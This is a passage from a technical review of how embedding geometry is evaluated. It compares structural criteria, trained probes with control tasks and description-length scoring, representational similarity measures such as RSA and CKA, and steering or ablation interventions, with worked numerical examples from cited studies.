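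The binding experiments have their own limits. Most scenes were artificial, because no collection of natural photographs contains every combination. The encoders trained on symbols never had to identify objects in a picture, but the researchers got similar results with encoders trained from scratch on pixels, including noisy and partly hidden objects. Whether a rule is "simple" also depends on the kind of network used to approximate it, although two methods based on decision trees gave similar results for CLIP and DINOv2.

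### Which way does the inference run?

The theorem derives the geometry from perfect, stable generalisation. A structural test must instead infer expected performance from observed geometry, and this converse holds exactly only for additive, orthogonal embeddings in the two-valued setting. The slanted arrangement shows that additivity alone is not sufficient, and the bent one shows that approximate stability allows other geometries. The evidence for trained encoders is correlational.

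Orderly geometry can also appear when no generalisation is needed. Another experiment in the necessity paper optimised embeddings and readouts together to classify grids of up to ten concepts. On the smaller grids, training included every combination, so no new combinations were left to generalise to. Most of the resulting embeddings still had an R² of at least 0.7. Ordinary classification may therefore favour additive embeddings on its own.

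Experiments can go beyond correlation by changing what a network learns and testing whether its geometry and generalisation change together. Rydel (2026) did this in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, using small linear networks that represent relations as vectors to be added. Two-layer networks trained on one extra fact, which settled how two relations combine, reached 100% accuracy on untrained combinations, compared with 3% for identical networks without it. The extra fact also reduced the geometric error about thirtyfold. But an answer counts as correct in these networks when the output is nearest to the right point, so accuracy is itself a geometric measure. A stronger experiment would make a trained encoder more or less additive while preserving its accuracy on familiar combinations, then test it on new ones.

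## How do structural criteria compare with trained probes?

The linear readouts that recognised colours and shapes in new combinations are a special case of probing, the most common way to find out what embeddings contain. A researcher who wants to know whether an encoder represents parts of speech, for instance, takes four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that its vectors stay the same throughout.
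2. Compute vectors for words that people have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the vectors.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on words in sentences left out of the training.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to current open models. Its probe, a logistic regression, uses the vector at a sentence's last token to predict whether the sentence is grammatical.

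### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe may reach high accuracy because the vectors group nouns together, or because they only identify each word and the probe learns from the training labels which words are nouns. If the vectors preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling. The same problem arose in the first section, where a lookup table made compositionality trivial.

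Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. The probe can predict such labels only by memorising them word by word. They then define

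selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo's first contextual layer, using 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real labels but by more than 20 on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

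Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe's higher accuracy there may not mean that the layer represents parts of speech better.

Not everyone accepts this remedy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the best model for the task simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a control accuracy of 74.48% for a method that its other tests had favoured, and questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Any word-by-word labelling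 is easier to memorise when the encoder clearly identifies each word. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the preference for simple probes is also disputed, because a more flexible probe can give a better estimate of how much information the vectors contain.

### Scoring the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, while a receiver has only the vectors. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

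One solution is to send the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next one. If a few examples reveal the pattern, the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorise individual words, every new word is expensive.

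The other solution charges for the probe's weights directly. It adds the cost of the labels to a penalty that grows with the precision the weights need. For ELMo, this method gave the following results:

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random labels (%) | Description length, real / random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

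At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels take far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Their method also removes unneeded units from the probe, which starts with 1,000 in each of its two hidden layers. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real labels, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

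ELMo's layer 1 does best on description length, but layer 2 does best on selectivity. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control task, so a layer can score higher just because it makes words harder to identify. The description length of the real labels doesn't improve for that reason.

Both methods remain in use, and researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors from different points in a model's written reasoning to predict which of them can restore a correct answer. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and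 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) keeps every word sequence in the test set out of the training set, so memorising them can't help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description length.

### Recoverable or visible

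A probe tests whether some learned weighting of the coordinates can extract a property, while a fixed criterion tests whether the property is visible in the unweighted distances or angles. The results can differ when the property lies in a direction with little variance.

Suppose an encoder's first two coordinates reflect wording and its third reflects negation (the numbers are invented):

| | Embedding | Third coordinate × 10 |
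|---|---|---|
| The shop is open | (4, 3, 0.1) | (4, 3, 1) |
| The store is open for business | (3, 4, 0.1) | (3, 4, 1) |
| The shop is not open | (4, 3, −0.1) | (4, 3, −1) |
| Cosine of original and paraphrase | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| Cosine of original and negation | 0.999 | 0.923 |

A probe that reads only the third coordinate detects negation perfectly in both columns, but only the second column meets the criterion that the paraphrase be closer than the negation.

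A probe can make up for a coordinate's small scale with a large weight, but training may not reach that weight, as with the matrix M earlier. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) therefore rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training their probes, and call this step essential.

A space can also meet a structural criterion when a linear probe fails. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and another does the same for the verb. Sentences whose subject and verb agree lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the others lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe for agreement can reach at most 75% accuracy if the four kinds are equally common. Yet the space meets the criterion that sentences that match in both subject number and verb number should be closest to each other. A failed linear probe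 is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) also notes.

Zhang and colleagues report that cosine similarity and probe accuracy disagreed for a model that produces intermediate vectors between processing a picture and answering a question about it. Training pulls these vectors towards the embedding of the relevant part of the picture. Across five versions of the model, the cosine similarity between the vectors and these target embeddings had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy on a visual search test, while the accuracy of a linear probe for the answer had a correlation of 0.98.

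However, that probe read a later vector, from which the model produces its answer. When the probe read the intermediate vector instead, the correlation was only 0.20. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the choice of vector. Also, three of the five versions have about 70% accuracy and cosines of 0.46 to 0.56, while the other two have 57% accuracy and cosines of about 0.77, so the correlations reflect little more than the difference between these two groups.

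### Three embeddings of the same sentence

In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared cosines with probe results on many more tasks. They embedded each sentence in three ways: the average of its token vectors, the vector of the special token that BERT-type models place at the start of every input, and the vector of one random token.

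In all four models tested, the average was close to the random token's vector. It was close to the start token's vector only in RoBERTa, and almost at right angles to it in DeBERTa and Electra. If closeness meant shared information, the average and the start token should perform alike in RoBERTa and differently in Electra.

Nastase and Merlo trained linear probes on FlashHolmes, a benchmark of 216 linguistic tasks. These are the average scores on its tasks about word forms, such as whether a noun and its determiner agree:

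| | Average of tokens | Start token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.559 |
| RoBERTa | 0.667 | 0.339 | 0.521 |
| DeBERTa | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.652 |
| Electra | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.696 |

The results are the opposite of what was predicted. The average and the start token perform almost equally in Electra, where they are nearly perpendicular, and very differently in RoBERTa, where they are close. The same pattern holds on the syntax tasks, where the average and the start token score 0.819 and 0.774 in Electra but 0.723 and 0.435 in RoBERTa.

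The RoBERTa result may be due more to the probe than to the embedding. Many of the start token's scores are close to 0.333. If the score is an F1 averaged over both answers, a probe would get 0.333 on a balanced two-way task by giving the same answer every time. Yet the same vectors scored 0.789 in another experiment, where a larger network had to pick, out of eight sentences, the one whose phrases matched the input in type and grammatical number. The vectors therefore contain information about number that the linear probes apparently failed to extract. This could happen if the vectors differ very little between sentences, as in the shop example. DeBERTa, by contrast, did well with linear probes but scored no more than 0.33 with the larger network.

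The Electra result is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that cosines within one space are uninformative. If we rotate every vector in a plane by 90 degrees, each ends up at right angles to its old position, but the cosines between them stay the same. A rotation can't be the whole explanation for Electra, because the larger network scored 0.999 on start-token vectors after training only on averages, so both kinds of vector must hold the relevant information in much the same place.

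One probe can work for both kinds of embedding even when the cosine between them is near zero. Suppose the average is (10, 0, s) and the start token's vector is (0, 10, s), where s is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. Their cosine is about 0.01, but a probe that uses only the third coordinate can distinguish singular from plural in both. The study therefore shows that the cosine between two kinds of embedding doesn't reliably indicate how much information they share. Most structural criteria compare different texts embedded in the same way, and the study didn't test those criteria against the probes.

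### Adjectives and nouns in language models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what they could extract from language models with the answers the models gave. They tested 12 models, made up of a basic, an instruction-tuned and a larger version from each of four families (LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2). The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores when they put the questions to the models directly:

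| Dataset | Example | Scores of models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| AddOne | Setting a new record implies setting a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief | 12.6 to 78.5 |
| PLANE | A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal | 33.3 to 42.7 |
| CompComb | A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not | 45.2 to 95.6 |

Larger and instruction-tuned models often did worse. On AddOne, the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters fell from 78.0 to 18.0 after instruction tuning.

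Dhar and colleagues then examined every fifth layer. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained linear probes to predict the correct answer. For CompComb, they used a fixed criterion, that "coat" should have a higher cosine with "trenchcoat" than with "turncoat". The results were above a random baseline in all models and layers and changed little with model size or instruction tuning. On AddOne and PLANE, they usually peaked in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't reliably express it.

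The models' scores are hard to interpret, however. If a model gives the same answer to every question, and that answer is right for a share p of them, its F1 score weighted by class size is

2p² / (1 + p)

With balanced answers, a constant answer is right half the time (p = 0.5) and scores 33.3. Five of the 12 models got exactly this score on PLANE. On AddOne, three models from different families got exactly 78.49, the highest score. A constant answer would also get this score if it were right about 85% of the time. Some of the variation between models may therefore reflect which answer they favour rather than how well they combine adjectives with nouns.

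Probes can also take a shortcut by memorising individual adjectives. AddOne's 4,481 labelled training examples are enough for a probe to learn that "alleged" tends to block the inference and "new" doesn't, without combining either adjective with a noun. A control task that gave each adjective a random label would show how much a probe can memorise this way. CompComb has only 45 items, so each one changes the score by more than two percentage points.

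### Present but unused?

When a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers, this shows that a trained classifier can extract information the answers don't reflect, but not that the model made the inference and then didn't use it. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't determine whether a model uses the information.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner example of such a gap because it trained a probe only on cases where the model answered wrongly. The probe still recovered the right answer from the model's final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The model was wrong in every case, so the probe can't have succeeded by copying its output. Finding out what the model does use requires changing its vectors and observing the effect. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, removing the directions that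 probes relied on had about the same effect as removing random ones.

With embedding models, it's often easier to see which information is used, because the user chooses how to compare the vectors. A search engine that ranks the shop sentences by cosine similarity puts the negation above the paraphrase. A cosine criterion can predict this mistake, but a probe can't.

### What each method requires

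A probe needs labels for each property and a choice of classifier, and the ELMo results show how much that choice matters. A fixed criterion needs no training, but the evaluator has to choose a similarity measure and justify a theory of good structure, such as the claim that a sentence should be closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Criteria often need specially written texts too, so they don't always take less work than probes.

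Tree reconstruction error with a learned rule lies between fixed structural criteria and trained probes. It needs labels and fitted weights, as a probe does, and a distance measure, as a fixed criterion does. Sylvain and colleagues' comparison with random attributes serves the same purpose as a control task.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that a good reconstruction can supply the probe. They fitted embeddings of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" with one contribution for each word in its role:

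h ≈ W vec(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

Here each word and each role has its own vector. The operator ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of the word vector by every coordinate of the role vector, and vec lists the products as a single vector. The fit also determines W and b. It explained more than 90% of the variance in three embedding models and more than 60% in three language models.

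Undoing W in the formula and then isolating one role gives a linear probe for the subject, verb or object without further training. These probes were largely as accurate as conventionally trained ones. In this case, the additive structure explains why a linear probe works. But the trained probes were also accurate in the language models, where the formula fit less closely, so an accurate probe doesn't imply that the parts account for most of the embedding.

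Reconstruction can also capture information that a linear probe misses. In small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers, linear probes failed to identify the numbers at some positions. Zhang and McCoy replaced the networks' internal vectors with their reconstructions, and the networks still produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time on average. Both experiments used inputs with a fixed structure (either six numbers or a subject, verb and object), so the researchers knew the parts and their roles in advance.

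## How do they compare with similarity measures and interventions?

Probes and structural criteria test for properties that the evaluator names in advance. Similarity measures instead compare how two spaces arrange the same items. The second space may come from another encoder, a brain or an expert's classification. In an intervention, the evaluator changes part of a representation and records how the model's behaviour changes.

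### Comparing tables of distances

One encoder may output 384 numbers and another 4,096, so nobody can compute a cosine between their vectors. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances instead. As *Representational geometry* explains, this makes it unnecessary to match the units of one system with those of the other. The method has three steps:

1. Embed the same items with both encoders.
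2. Compute the distance between every pair of items, separately in each space.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank.

With three items there are three pairs (the distances are invented):

| Pair | Encoder A | Rank | Encoder B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| dog, car | 0.70 | 2 | 0.80 | 3 |
| wolf, car | 0.90 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |

Both encoders place "dog" and "wolf" closest together, but they disagree about which of the two is further from "car". The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8), or 0.5. Three pairs have only six possible orders, so even perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in six.

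RSA can find agreement that direct comparison misses. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two sets of concepts inside one language model, 18 expressions for states of water and a range of temperatures. It compared steps within each set, such as from icy water to boiling water and from 1 °C to 100 °C. Matching steps were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07, but the distances among the water steps correlated at 0.62 with the distances among the Celsius steps. With shuffled labels, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever their labels. The evidence of agreement is therefore the rise from 0.31 to 0.62.

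### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row per item and one column per coordinate of the first encoder, and let Y be the same for the second encoder. After subtracting each column's mean,

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

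where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products, one for each encoder, with an entry for every pair of items. A value of 1 means that the two tables are proportional.

Suppose one encoder places four items at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If a second encoder rotates all four points, the CKA between the two is 1. If it instead multiplies the first coordinate by ten, CKA falls to 1616 / (5.66 × 400), or 0.71, even though a fitted linear readout could make the same predictions from either space.

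An older measure, canonical correlation, would still give 1. Guo and colleagues used it to relate concept labels to embeddings. The three measures respond differently to changes in one encoder's embeddings:

| Change | RSA with cosine distances and ranks | Linear CKA | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the space | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Double every coordinate | No effect | No effect | No effect |
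| Add the same vector to every embedding | Can change the score | No effect | No effect |
| Stretch one direction | Can change the score | Can change the score | No effect |

Choosing a measure means deciding which of these changes matter. Kornblith and colleagues argue that stretching matters, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions with high variance, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions. They also prove that a measure which ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to every encoder with at least as many coordinates as there are items, unless some items' vectors are linearly dependent. This happens because a linear map can turn any such arrangement of the items into any other. Guo and colleagues left Llama 2 out of one test for a similar reason.

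Ignoring stretching is reasonable if you always fit a readout, but not if you rank texts by cosine. CKA makes milder assumptions, but even these can mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that raw RSA and CKA scores change when features are duplicated, so two networks that compute the same thing may not get a high score.

CKA also rises with the number of coordinates. For two unrelated sets of random noise with d coordinates and n items, it comes to roughly d / (n + d), which is 0.5 when d and n are equal. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by shuffling which items correspond. They then rescale the score s to

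(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and set negative results to zero. This has the same form as the earlier correction for crowding, but τ is a value that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, not their average.

The correction changed the well-known finding that vision and language models develop more similar representations as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether an item has the same nearest neighbours in both spaces. As models become more capable, they therefore seem to place more of the same items close together, but there is much less evidence that their overall geometry converges.

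### An outside theory as the reference

Two encoders can resemble each other because they make the same mistakes. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, therefore took their reference from psychiatry. They used posts from 28 Reddit communities, including 17 about mental health topics, such as anxiety and alcoholism, and 11 controls on topics such as jokes and personal finance.

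Two annotators marked which of 14 symptoms, such as fatigue or excessive worry, characterise each community. They agreed on 94.1% of the entries, and a third person settled the rest. The expert distance between two communities is the share of their combined symptoms that they don't have in common. The anxiety community has five symptoms and the ADHD community has four of those five, so their distance is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. For the encoder's table, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and computed the cosine distance between each pair of averages.

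They tested two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, before and after fine-tuning it to recognise which community a post came from. The table gives the rank correlations with the expert distances:

| | All 28 communities | 17 mental-health communities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, original | 0.703 | 0.541 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.712 |
| 4 billion parameters, original | 0.735 | 0.628 |
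| 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.789 | 0.763 |

The first column makes the encoders look better than they are. The controls have no symptoms by definition, so only 136 of the 378 pairs show which symptoms two communities share. A table that records only whether both communities are in the same group correlates with the expert table at 0.71, so an encoder that only distinguished mental-health communities from controls would score higher than the original small model. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the second column as their main result.

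That column shows moderate agreement before fine-tuning and clearly higher agreement afterwards, even though the training labels were communities, not symptoms. The agreement could still come from the topics each community discusses. When the researchers controlled for topic, correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 remained. But judging from the figures, this check covered all 28 communities, so some of the remaining correlation may again come from the split between the two groups.

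Zhu and colleagues also warn that a global correlation can hide local failures. Addiction and alcoholism have identical symptoms in the expert table, which makes them the closest pair. If an encoder ranked all the other mental-health pairs exactly as the experts do but put this one last, the correlation would still be 0.96. The study doesn't show how common such errors are, because it analyzes local structure in the Reddit data only qualitatively, and its local scores come from a simulation with six invented categories.

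A disagreement may also come from a flaw in the reference. The expert table lists no shared symptoms for ADHD and autism, so it puts them as far apart as ADHD and jokes, although the two conditions often occur together. An encoder that placed the ADHD and autism communities close together would therefore score lower.

### Features that take up little space

RSA, CKA and cosine criteria all depend mostly on the features that vary most across the embeddings. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, argue that such features needn't be the most important ones. Their main evidence comes from an earlier study by three of the same researchers, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to give two separate answers about a list of 32 zeros and ones:

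easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Five of the inputs are A, W, X, Y and Z, and the rest are noise. The easy answer copies A. The hard answer is 1 if an odd number of W, X, Y and Z are 1. The network learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists, reading both from its final hidden layer in the same way. The researchers then predicted the layer's activations from each answer and calculated R², the share of the variance that the predictions explain. R² was over 50% for the easy answer and only about 5% for the hard one.

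Learning order is part of the reason, since the gap narrowed when the researchers taught the network the hard feature first. The other part is that a network can compute the hard feature in several ways that no linear map can turn into one another, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

This imbalance distorts comparisons between networks. In RSA, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less alike than networks trained on different features. CKA can be distorted in the same way. Suppose two encoders share one feature, and each has a second feature unrelated to the other's. If the shared feature has ten times the variance of each second feature, their CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99.

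A cosine criterion can fail on a feature that a linear readout recovers without error. Suppose embeddings have the form (±√10, ±1), where the first coordinate is the easy feature and the second is the hard one. Two inputs that agree only on the easy feature have a cosine of 9/11, or 0.82, while two that agree only on the hard feature have a cosine of −0.82. A criterion that expects inputs with the same hard feature to be closer would fail on these pairs. Switching from straight-line distance to cosine didn't remove the problem in the experiments either.

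The shop example in the previous section assumed that negation lay in a direction with little variance. Lampinen and colleagues show how training can leave a feature with little variance even when the network computes it perfectly. A representation may likewise pass a cosine criterion only because it captures easy features such as topic.

Giving every direction the same variance is only a partial solution. A network with two outputs needs only two directions in its final layer, so equalising the variances there would mostly amplify noise. The harder feature also sometimes dominates. In one image experiment, a ResNet (a common type of network) represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned shape more slowly.

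The most extreme example in *Representation biases* is homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the correct value. The calculation can be perfectly systematic and even compositional while the encrypted numbers show no readable structure. This shows that compositional computation doesn't strictly require orderly geometry, although the method is too slow for many practical uses and so isn't a realistic model of a trained network.

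### Changing the representation

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the network used the directions they had found. For each feature, they took the difference between the representations predicted with the feature present and absent, then added a multiple of this difference to the hidden layer. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input. Its answer about the other feature stayed the same, except after extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, so its low variance did not make it less influential.

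Researchers make similar changes inside language models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses both of the standard operations, adding a direction and removing it. If h is the representation, v a direction of length 1, μ the average representation and α the strength of the change, then

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v) v

For example, if h = (3, 2), μ = (1, 0) and v = (1, 0), removing v gives (1, 2), which returns the first coordinate to its average and leaves the second unchanged. As a control, the paper also adds random vectors of the same length as the real change, since any large disturbance might alter the output.

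Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied when adding a direction works, using 50 concepts and four language models. They measured how strongly a model expressed a concept by the total probability it gave to words associated with the concept. For a small change along v, the effect on this total is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

J describes how the later layers turn a small change in h into changes in the scores of possible next words, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviation σ and the correlation Corr weight each word by its current probability. Shafran and Geva name the factors as follows:

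- Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how much the change affects the output at all.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), measures how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If that probability is q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.1 when q is 0.01.
- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), measures whether the change favours the concept's words over others.

In the experiments, low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction made the concept less likely. The output was sensitive to a median of about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, which is roughly 1% of the dimensions. These directions changed with the context.

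Linear probes often found directions with little effect on the output. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to the sensitive directions, the median success of steering rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. Two directions can therefore detect a concept almost equally well but differ greatly in their effect on the output. Measurements of h alone can't distinguish them, because J depends on the layers after h. Geometry can suggest that a model uses a direction, but testing this requires changing the representation and running the rest of the model.

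The outcome of an intervention sometimes contradicts the prediction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small language model that did worse than chance on prompts with a repeated name. One direction in its representations indicated whether the name had occurred before. If that direction caused the errors, removing it should have helped, but the errors got worse.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether closeness to a probe's direction is enough to identify the features that affect a model's output. They trained a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B and split the model's representations into thousands of features. Removing features that were close to the probe's direction but ranked low for estimated influence on the output changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 1% for random features. Removing features that ranked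 high for both closeness and influence changed 13% to 27%. This larger effect is partly due to choosing features for their estimated influence, but the 6% result shows that closeness alone is a poor guide to a feature's effect on the output.

Interventions can miss components too, because they test only those that someone has already found, often with methods that favour features with a large variance. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a strong intervention on one component can also overwhelm others that normally contribute, making the altered component look like the only cause.

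For embedding models, interventions are most informative in the earlier layers, because removing a direction from the final vector usually just means recomputing the cosine similarities.

### The methods side by side

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions:

| Method | Question answered | Inputs needed | Changes ignored | Typical false conclusion |
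|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural criteria | Do embeddings stand in a stated relation? | Texts or labels that fit the relation, and a similarity measure | Rotation and uniform scaling, if the measure is cosine | The encoder failed, so it lacks the information |
| Probes | Can a simple readout extract a property? | Labels and a type of classifier | Any invertible linear change, if the probe is linear and adapts fully | The model uses the property |
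| Similarity measures | Do two spaces arrange the same items alike? | The same items in both spaces, or an outside table of distances | Rotation and uniform scaling, and sometimes more | Similar spaces perform the same computation |
| Interventions | Does changing a component change behaviour as predicted? | Access to the model's internals, a candidate component and a measure of behaviour | Anything that doesn't affect the measured behaviour | The component is the only cause |
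| Task scores | How well does the encoder perform on these inputs? | A dataset with known answers | Anything that doesn't affect the score | A high score means orderly representations |
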